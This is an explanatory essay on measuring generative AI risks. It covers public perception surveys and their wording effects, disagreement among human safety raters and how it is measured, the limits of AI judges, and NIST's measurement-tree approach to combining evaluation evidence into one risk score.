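Brauner and colleagues supplied all the statements that participants rated. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) also asked people to think of failures themselves. In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios to illustrate 12 kinds of failure, including invented facts, biased data and malicious use. Eight experts reviewed the scenarios and confirmed that 21 showed the intended failure. The researchers discussed the other three and moved two to a different category.

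Each participant saw one scenario. Half read only about how someone was using the chatbot, for example to find a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and then described something that could go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts, and judged how likely it was. Finally, everyone described a possible consequence.

Participants asked to think of a failure mostly described bad output. Poor or unsatisfactory answers came up in 27.8% of responses and invented facts in 26.7%. Very few mentioned malicious use, improper collection of training data or developers' failure to explain a system's limits, though the researchers had written scenarios about all three. People who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and some may avoid the technology for that reason.

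Li and colleagues conclude that people are often unaware of failures that begin before a chatbot writes its answer. That may be true, but they asked participants for only one thing that could go wrong. Someone who wrote about invented facts may also have known about the misuse of personal data. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have made people less likely to think of malicious users. The researchers could have learned more by showing everyone a list of failures afterwards and asking which they already knew about.

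The failures people judged most likely were different from the ones they thought of first. Everyone who read about pupils using the chatbot to write their essays considered it very likely, while only one person thought a gibberish reply was very likely. These results are rough because each version of a scenario had only about 20 people, but they show that how easily a failure comes to mind and how likely people think it is are separate measures.

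The harms people expected depended heavily on the setting. Li and colleagues classed both the nut recipe and a wrong trivia-night answer about African countries as lapses in common-sense reasoning, but participants associated the recipe with bodily injury and the trivia answer with false beliefs and wasted time. One participant had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for a friend with an allergy, because "It could be life and death." A general question about trust in AI recipes would not have revealed that distinction.

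### What changes with the wording of a poll

Polls usually ask about AI in general, and small changes to a question can change the answers a lot. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent US surveys of randomly recruited participants. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

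The ratio of negative to positive answers is nearly six to one in Pew's survey and less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Pew's middle answer probably explains much of the difference, though the two surveys also asked about different things in different months. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so readers can be fairly confident that this is true of Americans in general, but not about how large the gap is. People outside Pew's 9% should not all be counted as opponents of AI.

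Some survey questions raise the worry they are meant to measure. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. When Li and colleagues asked for views on AI's impact without naming any risk, the worries people mentioned most included job losses (12.8%) and environmental damage (11.6%). The Quinnipiac figure shows how many people share a worry once it is raised, while the other figures show which worries people mention unprompted. Someone could also answer "somewhat concerned" because they think extinction is very unlikely but still worth worrying about.

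Some survey respondents have no opinion. Eileen Yam, who oversees Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that Pew often offers the answer "Not sure". On some questions, about a fifth of people choose it. Without that option, some of them would pick another answer, and the results would show opinions they don't hold. Pew also avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias", because people can't give a meaningful opinion about something they don't understand.

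The choice of question also affects whether American opinion of AI appears to have barely changed recently or become considerably more negative. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of people who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in the past year.

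Bad sampling can distort results far more than wording. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% agreed. Li and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys, and 93% of them already used generative AI. The study's percentages are therefore poor estimates for the whole country, but it still helps show what kinds of failure people think of.

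American results also don't generalize to the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults felt positive about AI than negative.

### Named risks, scenarios, votes and panels

Direct questions about named risks are easy to ask and compare, but people may worry more about a risk when a survey names it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a survey of 139 students, most of them in computing and data science. The students first rated their concern about 12 named risks, then rated the risk of ten AI applications in scenarios that didn't name any risks. The named risks averaged 3.70 out of 5 and the applications 2.98. Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits scored only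 3.14.

In the paper's interpretation, students know about risks in the abstract but fail to recognise them in practice. But a student can reasonably be very worried about privacy in society and still think that one smart speaker is fairly harmless. The students also rated "concern" in one part and "risk" in the other, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing.

Scenarios seem to have had the opposite effect in the study by Li and colleagues, where most participants thought the failures and their consequences were likely. The researchers suggest that realistic stories make risks easier to relate to. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues' participants read about a failure or were asked to imagine one, whereas the students read about applications that seemed to be working normally. A scenario can therefore raise or lower perceived risk, depending on what it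 leads people to picture. An evaluator could measure this effect by randomly assigning participants to read a version with or without a failure, then asking all of them how risky the application is.

Voting on statements gives participants some control over the list of risks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a vote by 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, on how to make AI safe for the public. Participants saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred, and they could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants wrote the other 44, including all the top five. The top statement was that people should understand AI fully and that over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern".

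The organisers, who run a nonprofit that seeks public input on AI, concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. But general statements have an advantage in this kind of vote because few people disagree with them. The fourth-placed statement, for example, was that AI should be used to help people and not hurt them, which covers almost every specific risk. The winning statement combined two ideas, so its votes don't show which one people cared about. The scores also show only the order of people's priorities, because a statement can win most of its contests whether voters consider all the listed problems minor or all of them grave.

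Moderators removed statements that the organisers couldn't act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This made sense because the organisers wanted to find risks that companies could test for, and OpenAI had agreed to respond to the results. But it means the vote doesn't measure how many people want AI development to stop.

Group discussion can bring out reasons that a vote can't record. Six of the voters later met OpenAI at a roundtable. One said that GPS had stopped people memorising routes, and worried that AI would weaken their ability to think for themselves, as she already saw in her own use of ChatGPT. Six volunteers can't represent the public, but an evaluator could test her concern by measuring how well people solve problems alone after months of using a chatbot.

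Larger exercises, such as citizens' assemblies, choose people by lottery and give them several days to hear from experts and discuss the issue. By the end, members know much more than the average citizen, so their conclusions suggest what the public might think if it had the same information. The organisers' choice of speakers and a few confident members can sway the group. If members privately record their views before and after, the organisers can at least see how far opinions moved.

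Expert panels are useful when a decision requires a number but nobody has the data to calculate it. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts first estimate the number separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their numbers. They repeat this until the estimates settle. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or admit a mistake.

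Suppose five experts estimate how many dangerous answers a new pharmacy chatbot will give in 10,000 conversations. Their first estimates are 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100, with a median of 5. The expert who said 100 explains that some drugs have the same brand name as a different drug abroad, which none of the others had considered. In the second round, the estimates are 8, 10, 20, 30 and 60, with a median of 20. The panel has improved its estimate if the point about brand names is correct. If the experts had moved towards the first median to avoid standing out, they would have agreed more closely without learning anything. The facilitator should therefore keep the original estimates and the reasons for each change, and compare the estimates with the chatbot's record once it is in use. More rounds won't help if all the experts have overlooked the same problem.

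### What perceptions are evidence of

When experts consider an AI system much less risky than the public does, the public may be mistaken, know something the experts don't, or care about things the experts' measure leaves out.

The best argument for treating perceptions as errors to correct is that safety budgets are limited. If a government spends its money on preventing a rare failure that frightens people, it has less to spend on a common one that does more harm. Slovic and colleagues make this point about accidents with many victims, since spending more to prevent them can lead to more deaths in small accidents. People also have false beliefs about AI. One participant in Li and colleagues' study described AI as "non biased and fact based", and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

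Public concern can also grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm. They argued that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken people's response to a hazard. For example, a widely reported chatbot scandal could double the number of worried people without any change in how often chatbots fail.

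This argument works best where experts have good data. They can count how often a chatbot gives wrong answers about medicines, and anyone whose guess is far from the count is wrong. Nobody has such data on what AI will do to employment or human survival over the next decade, so experts' views on these are also judgements, though better informed ones. Even mistaken perceptions are worth measuring. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic argues that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers don't understand how people respond to risk.

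People can also know things experts don't, because they see what happens when a system is used. Li and colleagues started with a list of harms drawn from reported incidents and added several that participants raised, including punishment at school or work for using AI without permission. An engineer testing a chatbot in a laboratory would probably not think of that. But users rarely see how a developer collected its training data, and a user who has had one bad experience doesn't know how common it is. Their reports are therefore most useful for deciding what to test.

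The case for treating perceptions as values rests largely on the finding that laypeople can estimate annual deaths reasonably well and still judge "risk" differently from experts. Better statistics on deaths wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because laypeople also consider things like fairness and whether the people at risk have any control. Loakman and Lin found a similar disagreement about consent. In their survey, 31% of 76 AI practitioners thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material without explicit consent, but only 4% of 212 members of the public agreed. Both groups were volunteers, so the percentages are rough. Technical expertise can't settle whether artists should have a say in how companies use their work. Loakman and Lin also note that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help their careers.

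The social scientists Douglas and Wildavsky argued in 1982 that social processes largely determine which dangers a society fears, and that psychometric studies ignore these processes. Otway and Thomas argued that same year that disputes about risk are really about who makes the decisions and who bears the hazards. If that is true of AI, a company can't win over its critics just by publishing a lower error rate.

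*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) offers some evidence that people's attitudes to different risks are related. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 US adults from a Pew survey into four groups by their views of AI. The largest group (42.8%) was concerned but pragmatic, and another 29.1% were extremely alarmed. Groups that were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other local road hazards as more serious. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people's worldviews shape how they see all kinds of risk. However, the same pattern would appear if some people tend to choose the strongest answer on any survey.

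Treating perceptions as values also has limits. Someone may object to a medical chatbot because they believe it sells patients' records, then drop the objection after learning that it doesn't. Most people may also be happy with a chatbot that works badly for speakers of a minority language, but their approval doesn't make it fair to those speakers.

An experiment could help to separate mistaken beliefs from values. Researchers could ask people how risky a particular chatbot is, give a random half of them accurate figures on its failures, and then ask everyone again. If the informed group moved towards the experts' rating, the original gap was at least partly due to mistaken beliefs. If people in that group could repeat the figures correctly but still rated the risk as high, they might distrust the figures or object on other grounds. The researchers would have to ask them why, and might learn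 of a problem that the experts had missed.

In the meantime, a survey can ask about facts, experiences and values separately. The pharmacy could ask its customers how many of the chatbot's answers in 1,000 they think are wrong, and compare their guesses with its records. It could ask what has gone wrong for them, and investigate any problem it hadn't known about. Even an accurate error count wouldn't show which trade-offs customers would accept, so the pharmacy could also ask whether they would accept the chatbot if it saved them a ten-minute wait but they could no longer speak to a pharmacist first.

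## Rating AI answers: human disagreement and AI judges

A survey can show what people expect to go wrong with a chatbot, but somebody also has to judge the answers it gives. Evaluators usually show each answer to several people, who read the conversation and say whether the chatbot's last reply was safe. The evaluators then combine the ratings into one label, most often by majority vote. That label may be used in a benchmark or in the data a developer uses to train its next model.

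### What a majority vote discards

Suppose someone asks the pharmacy's chatbot how to lose five kilos before a wedding, and it recommends a strict diet. The pharmacy asks 100 people, 20 of whom have had an eating disorder, whether the reply is safe. Fourteen of those 20 (70%) call it unsafe, as do 16 of the other 80 (20%). Altogether, 30% of the raters call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe".

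The reply would get the same label if all 100 people had approved of it, so the label doesn't show the objections of most of the people the diet is most likely to hurt. The raters may also differ from the chatbot's users. If half the customers who ask about fast weight loss have had an eating disorder, these figures suggest that 45% of all customers who ask about it would object.

With a small panel, the label depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note in *DICES Dataset* (2023) that most projects use only three to five raters per conversation. Three people drawn at random from the 100 would vote "safe" about four times in five, while three drawn from the 20 who have had an eating disorder would vote "unsafe" about as often. ARIA had nearly two risk assessments per conversation, far too few to reveal a difference like this.

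Evaluators can keep the information by publishing the share of unsafe ratings in each group alongside the label. They still have to decide what to do about the reply. A chatbot that avoided everything any group objected to would be of little use, so it makes sense to ask who would be harmed and how badly. Here, the chatbot could ask about eating disorders before suggesting a diet, which would take other customers a few seconds.

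### A hundred ratings for every conversation

Much of the later research on who considers which answers unsafe uses DICES, a dataset Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 Americans, balanced by age and ethnicity, and had each of them rate the same 350 of these conversations. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

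Each rater answered 16 safety questions, on matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule catches many kinds of problem, but it also lets mistakes on individual questions accumulate. A rater with a 1% chance of wrongly clicking "yes" on each question would mark about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe. Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

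Safety experts at the company also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have spotted breaches that an ordinary reader wouldn't know about. The majority may also have outvoted raters who saw a real problem.

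### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters may agree on 90 of 100 replies just because nearly all the replies are harmless. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used agreement coefficient, corrects for this. It compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement that would arise if someone shuffled the same ratings at random among the replies:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

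An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means that raters systematically disagree. For yes-or-no ratings, *RedactionBench* (2026) gives the two parts as

observed disagreement = (1/n) × Σ [2 × s × u ÷ (m − 1)]

expected disagreement = 2 × S × U ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

Here s and u are the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings for one reply, m is the number of people who rated it, and the sum runs over all replies with at least two ratings. S and U are the total numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings for these replies, and n is the total number of ratings.

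Suppose two raters agree that 86 of 100 replies are safe and 4 are unsafe, and disagree on the other 10. The observed disagreement is 0.10. Their 200 ratings include 182 "safe" and 18 "unsafe", so the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.165 and alpha is 0.39. If they had instead agreed that 45 replies were safe and 45 unsafe, and disagreed on 10, the expected disagreement would be about 0.50 and alpha would be 0.80. The raters agree on 90% of the replies in both cases, but alpha is lower in the first because chance alone would produce about 84% agreement, compared with 50% in the second.

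By convention, an alpha (a measure of agreement between raters) above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions, and one above 0.80 supports firm ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies this standard to a panel of five AI judges, which reached 0.91. People often agree much less. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), participants who chose the better of two AI answers reached 0.25, which the paper considers typical of subjective tasks. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, cites research arguing that fixed thresholds are too rigid for such tasks.

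### Why raters disagree

The coefficient measures how much raters disagree but not why. Sometimes they disagree because the instructions lack detail. In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists rated an AI system's teaching material and reached an alpha of 0.661 for one model's textbook summaries but only 0.048 for its multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests that raters need more detailed guidelines for the questions. Sometimes the reply is ambiguous. If a customer mentions a blood thinner and a herbal tea and the chatbot answers "That should be fine", raters may disagree about which of the two "that" refers to.

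Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the causes of disagreement in DICES. They fitted a short set of rules to each rater's verdicts and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters seemed to have misread the task. They called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Training raters better would probably fix this.

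Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions left it unclear whether this was acceptable, so more training wouldn't help until someone decided.

Some disagreements seemed to reflect raters' values. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Training all raters to give the same answer would raise alpha but hide that these groups want different things from a chatbot.

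Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear instructions and differences in values can be hard to separate, because a rule about changing the subject is itself a choice about values. The fitted rules only describe patterns in the ratings, and other rules might fit equally well. Researchers could test the explanations by clarifying the instructions and asking the same people to rate again. Any disagreement that remained would more likely be about values.

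### Separating groups from individuals

In one DICES conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe but only 36% of the 25 White raters did, so a panel of only the White raters would have labelled it safe. The groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap may not be typical.

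A comparison of group averages can also mislead because some people are simply strict. If one White rater calls nearly everything unsafe, their 350 ratings may look like 350 pieces of evidence about White raters. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating the tendencies of individuals and groups together:

rating = α + rater effect + conversation effect + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + error

The rater effect measures how strict one person is across all conversations, and the conversation effect measures how unsafe raters tend to find one conversation. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, and its β is the group's average difference from a reference group.

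Homan and colleagues fitted such models to ratings from 252 people in the United States and India. They found no clear differences by ethnicity alone or by gender alone, but South Asian women were considerably more likely than White raters to see a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. The estimates for the smallest groups are uncertain, since only ten raters were Indigenous.

These models mostly estimate average differences across all conversations, so a strong disagreement about lynching can disappear when averaged with hundreds of conversations on other topics. Homan and colleagues note that a model can also let a group's effect vary between conversations.

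In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) applied multilevel models to eight datasets. Age, gender and ethnicity accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and so did the cultural zone of the rater's country. A rater's group is therefore a weak predictor of how strict that rater will be, but it can matter a great deal for particular items. For example, all five raters from more traditional countries objected to a comment attacking the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from countries with secular values did.

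In most of the datasets, about 10% of the items had a more than 50% chance of being considered unsafe by exactly one of four cultural groups. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%, the share fell to about 3%, so the estimate depends a lot on how much certainty an evaluator wants.

How much groups differ also depends on the question they are asked. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated the harm in AI-generated images. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57 when raters were asked about harm to themselves and 0.53 when they were asked about harm to others.

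### How people judge corrected answers

Some developers use a second model to rewrite harmful answers before users see them. Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, asked 57 employees of a multinational company to judge answers rewritten by such a model. Participants first rated six rewritten answers for fairness or relevance without seeing the originals. They then saw the same six beside the originals, plus six new pairs, which they judged on whether the model had kept the meaning ("faithfulness") and removed the harm ("competence"). The researchers also interviewed 17 participants.

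Participants preferred the rewritten answer in 66.8% of the 684 comparisons. The share was 88% for fairness, 66% for competence and 63% for relevance, but only 51% for faithfulness. Each criterion had three examples, so these averages depend heavily on which examples were used. For competence, 98% preferred the rewritten answer about moral values and 90% the one about self-defence, but only 9% preferred the one about patriotism.

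The interviews suggest why people sometimes preferred the harmful original. For a prompt about whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious, the rewritten answer was safe but did not address the question. "If it isn't relevant, fairness doesn't help," one participant said. An evaluator who asks raters only about harm would not find out whether an answer was relevant. People also judged answers with grammatical mistakes to be less fair, so a poor fairness score may partly reflect bad grammar.

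Participants gave the rewritten answers lower scores after seeing the originals, perhaps because the comparison made them more critical. But everyone rated in the same order, so some of the drop may come from rating the same answer twice. A control group that rated the answers again without seeing the originals would have separated the two explanations. All the participants also worked for one company, and most had experience with AI, so the public might judge differently.

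### The same advice for different users

Raters usually know nothing about the person who asked the question. A healthy 27-year-old runner and a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia might both ask a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to cut calories moderately is fine for the runner but dangerous for the teenager. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of how much a user's circumstances matter.

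They took common questions about health and money from Reddit and had a language model turn them into prompts that anyone might send. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented user profiles with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, such as income and debt. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, little money and nobody to help them.

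GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for each profile. The table gives the range of the three models' average scores.

| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
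| Nothing | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

For highly vulnerable users, the ratings of the same answers fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". A generic score is therefore roughly accurate for people who need little protection but overstates safety for those who need the most.

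Users often mention something about themselves, which might lead a model to give safer advice. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the prompt. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and the other used those that users said they would be most likely to share. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic score. Results did not differ significantly between the two versions, partly because the two lists of five facts largely overlapped.

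Nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts, so the direction of the change is more convincing than its size. The judge may deduct points whenever a profile mentions hardship. The researchers could test this by asking clinicians and financial advisers to write good answers for the highly vulnerable profiles. If the judge also gave those answers a 3, its scores would depend on the profile rather than the advice.

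### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's output. The evaluator first writes a rubric that explains what each score means. For the pharmacy, a 1 might mean "could cause serious injury if the customer follows it" and a 7 might mean "correct, and tells the customer when to see a doctor". The judge's prompt contains the rubric, the customer's question, the chatbot's reply and any relevant background. The judge usually writes its reasoning before scoring the reply. Finally, people score a sample of the same replies, and the evaluator compares their scores with the judge's.

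Kempermann and colleagues had their AI judge assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, then whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. They read the judge's reasoning on a set of test cases and revised the prompt when the judge misread the rubric or favoured certain scores. They did not compare its scores with people's because that would have required specialists with extensive training.

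An AI judge can score thousands of conversations overnight, but the result may depend on which judge the evaluator picks. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the replies.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes comparing a judge with people by adding it to the human raters and recalculating alpha. If five people have an alpha of 0.45 and adding the judge leaves it there, the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. If alpha falls to 0.35, the judge agrees with them less. The method fits tasks without a single correct answer, but the overall alpha can obscure a judge's tendency to agree with one group on the few replies where groups differ.

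The evidence on such bias is mixed. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human raters on four tasks and found no clear bias towards any gender, race or level of education. The choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the item mattered more. Saakyan and colleagues gave models the harder task of predicting how each of four cultural groups would rate an item. On the dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models did not reliably beat a rule that always answers "unsafe".

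Saakyan and colleagues had slightly more success using models to find items on which cultural groups disagree. Their best model scored 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of disputed items a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Flagging every item in that test would have scored 0.67, so the gain is modest, but the models could help evaluators with a limited budget choose which items people should rate first.

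### When ratings miss the outcome

Human ratings are only a stand-in for what people care about. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) compared AI ratings with both expert judgement and a later outcome. They gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons for American pupils aged about nine to eleven. The models rated each lesson on seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video.

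The researchers measured the outcome, how much pupils learned, with value-added scores. These estimate how much more or less a teacher's pupils improved over a year than expected from their earlier results and circumstances.

Hardy and Kim measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares lessons in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten lessons make 45 pairs. If a model and the experts put 30 pairs in the same order and 15 in the opposite order, τ is 0.33. The model and the experts don't need to use the same scale, so it doesn't matter if the model gives higher scores throughout.

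The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the experts' ratings. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were no better at matching pupils' learning gains, and they often gave higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose pupils learned less. Models designed to reason at length did no better than comparable models without that feature.

Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge, and counting only the cases where three models agreed. Neither method improved agreement with learning, and combining models often made it worse. If the models all misjudge good teaching in the same way, using their consensus removes the errors specific to each model but keeps the shared one. Likewise, the alpha of 0.91 among five AI judges doesn't prove that their ratings were right.

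According to Hardy and Kim, the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, so a school probably would not solve the problem by changing its model or rewording its prompt. But the estimates are imprecise. The effect of the prompt alone has a median of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%.

The comparison is demanding because the models read part of a lesson while the experts watched a video, and a single lesson may not be typical of a teacher's year. Value-added scores are noisy, and test results don't capture everything a good teacher does. Noise would pull τ towards zero, but it alone wouldn't explain why many models' ratings correlated negatively with the learning gains. The data cover only mathematics in four school districts, and newer models may do better. Still, a school that chose an AI judge because it agreed with experts could reward the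 wrong teachers.

The same could happen at the pharmacy. Pharmacists may give high ratings to long replies that list every precaution, and an AI judge may learn to match those ratings almost perfectly. But if customers stop reading after two lines, a short reply such as "do not take these together" would protect them better, and the judge would be poor at predicting which replies keep customers safe.

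### When an AI judge is defensible

An AI judge is easiest to defend when the answer is visible in the text and qualified people agree on it, such as whether a reply warns against combining two named drugs. Rating whether a joke demeans a religious group doesn't meet these conditions, so an evaluator needs people from the groups concerned. When a rating depends on the user's circumstances, the judge needs a profile of the user, and someone has to check that it uses the profile sensibly.

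Overall agreement with people is a poor check on an AI judge when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies are dangerous and the judge catches 12 of them with no false alarms, it agrees with the pharmacists on 99.2% of the replies but misses 40% of the dangerous ones. The pharmacy should report the share of dangerous replies that the judge misses and the share of safe ones that it flags. It could have pharmacists reread every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest, then compare the judge's errors across question types and user groups. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the chatbot, because a judge that works well on short replies may fail on long ones.

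To claim that higher-rated replies are safer for customers, the pharmacy would also need to know what customers did. It could run a trial with volunteers and invented prescriptions, and have the judge score every conversation without being shown what the volunteer chose. If volunteers who received low-rated replies didn't choose dangerous combinations more often than the others, the pharmacy should revise the rubric before using the judge to choose a chatbot.

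## Combining different kinds of evidence into one score

Testing a chatbot in several ways produces several kinds of results, which may conflict. The pharmacy's chatbot might answer prepared questions well but give in to one attacker in three and irritate ordinary customers. A manager deciding whether to keep it will probably ask for one number. NIST's Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) gives an application a risk score from 0 to 10, along with the intermediate scores behind it. It relies on measurement trees, which NIST researchers introduced in *Branching Out*.

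### How a measurement tree works

To build a measurement tree, evaluators sort their data into groups, combine these into larger groups, and continue until one group contains everything. They then choose a summary function for each group, such as the mean or the maximum. The individual data points are the leaves of the tree, the groups are its other nodes, and the group that contains everything is the root. If group k consists of the subgroups a, b and c, its value is

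v(k) = Fₖ(v(a), v(b), v(c))

where Fₖ is the summary function for that group. The functions can differ from node to node, and a value needn't be a number. A language model could summarise customers' comments in a sentence, for example.

*Branching Out* illustrates this with two groups of data points, 1 and 3 in the first and 2 and 2 in the second. If every function is the mean, both groups get a 2 and so does the root. If every function is the maximum, the groups get 3 and 2, and the root gets 3. Ordinary accuracy is also a measurement tree, where each leaf is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, and the root is their mean.

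Two systems can get the same root score for different reasons, so *Branching Out* also defines what it means for one whole tree to rank below another. The trees must have the same shape and the same functions, and it must be possible to put each function's values in order. Then

M₁ ≤ M₂ if and only if v₁(k) ≤ v₂(k) at every node k

This is only a partial ordering, because some pairs of trees can't be ranked. Suppose the pharmacy scores three chatbots for bad advice and for leaks of personal data, and uses the mean as the root score. Chatbot A scores 2 for advice and 4 for leaks, B scores 3 and 5, and C scores 1 and 6. The root scores are 3, 4 and 3.5. A scores lower than B at every node, so it ranks as less risky. C gives better advice than A but leaks more, so neither ranks below the other, even though A has the lower root score. A manager who prefers A because of its root score assumes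 that a point for leaks matters as much as a point for bad advice.

In a large tree, few pairs of systems will have an order. If two equally good chatbots each had an even chance of doing better on each of ten unrelated questions, one or the other would win all ten only about once in 512 comparisons. Real questions are related, which makes that result more likely, but a buyer comparing two decent products still shouldn't expect either to win on every question.

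### From single answers to the root

A leaf in CoRIx is one person's answer to one question about one conversation, such as an annotator's judgement that the application broke its guardrail or a tester's rating of how helpful the application was. NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and then combines the answers in four steps.

| Step | Function in the pilot |
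|---|---|
| Answers to the same question → question score | Mean, or median for field testers |
| Question scores → annotator label or user perception | Mean, or median for field testers' perceptions |
| Annotator label and user perception → testing level | Mean |
| Model testing, red teaming and field testing → root | Maximum |

An invented example in NIST's workshop slides shows the first three steps. Three field testers answer one question with 2, 4 and 3 out of 4, and another with 0, 0 and 1. The medians are 3 and 0, or 0.75 and 0 as fractions of the top score, and their mean is 0.375. (The slides use a mean here, but the pilot later used a median.) Two annotators answer three questions with a top score of 5, giving 4 and 3 on the first, 1 and 1 on the second, and 3 and 2 on the third. The averages are 3.5, 1 and 2.5, and their mean as a fraction of 5 is the annotator score, 0.467. The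 field testing score is the mean of 0.375 and 0.467, or about 0.42. The slides give 0.454 instead, because the annotator averages they show don't match the answers.

The pilot trees cover only what NIST calls validity and reliability, which here means whether an application does its intended job and keeps doing it without failure. *Branching Out* presents trees for three applications, each with a different task. The trees use annotations of 196 sessions, along with questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Model testing produced no data on user perceptions because an engineer typically ran the scripts.

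| Risk score, 0 to 10 | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
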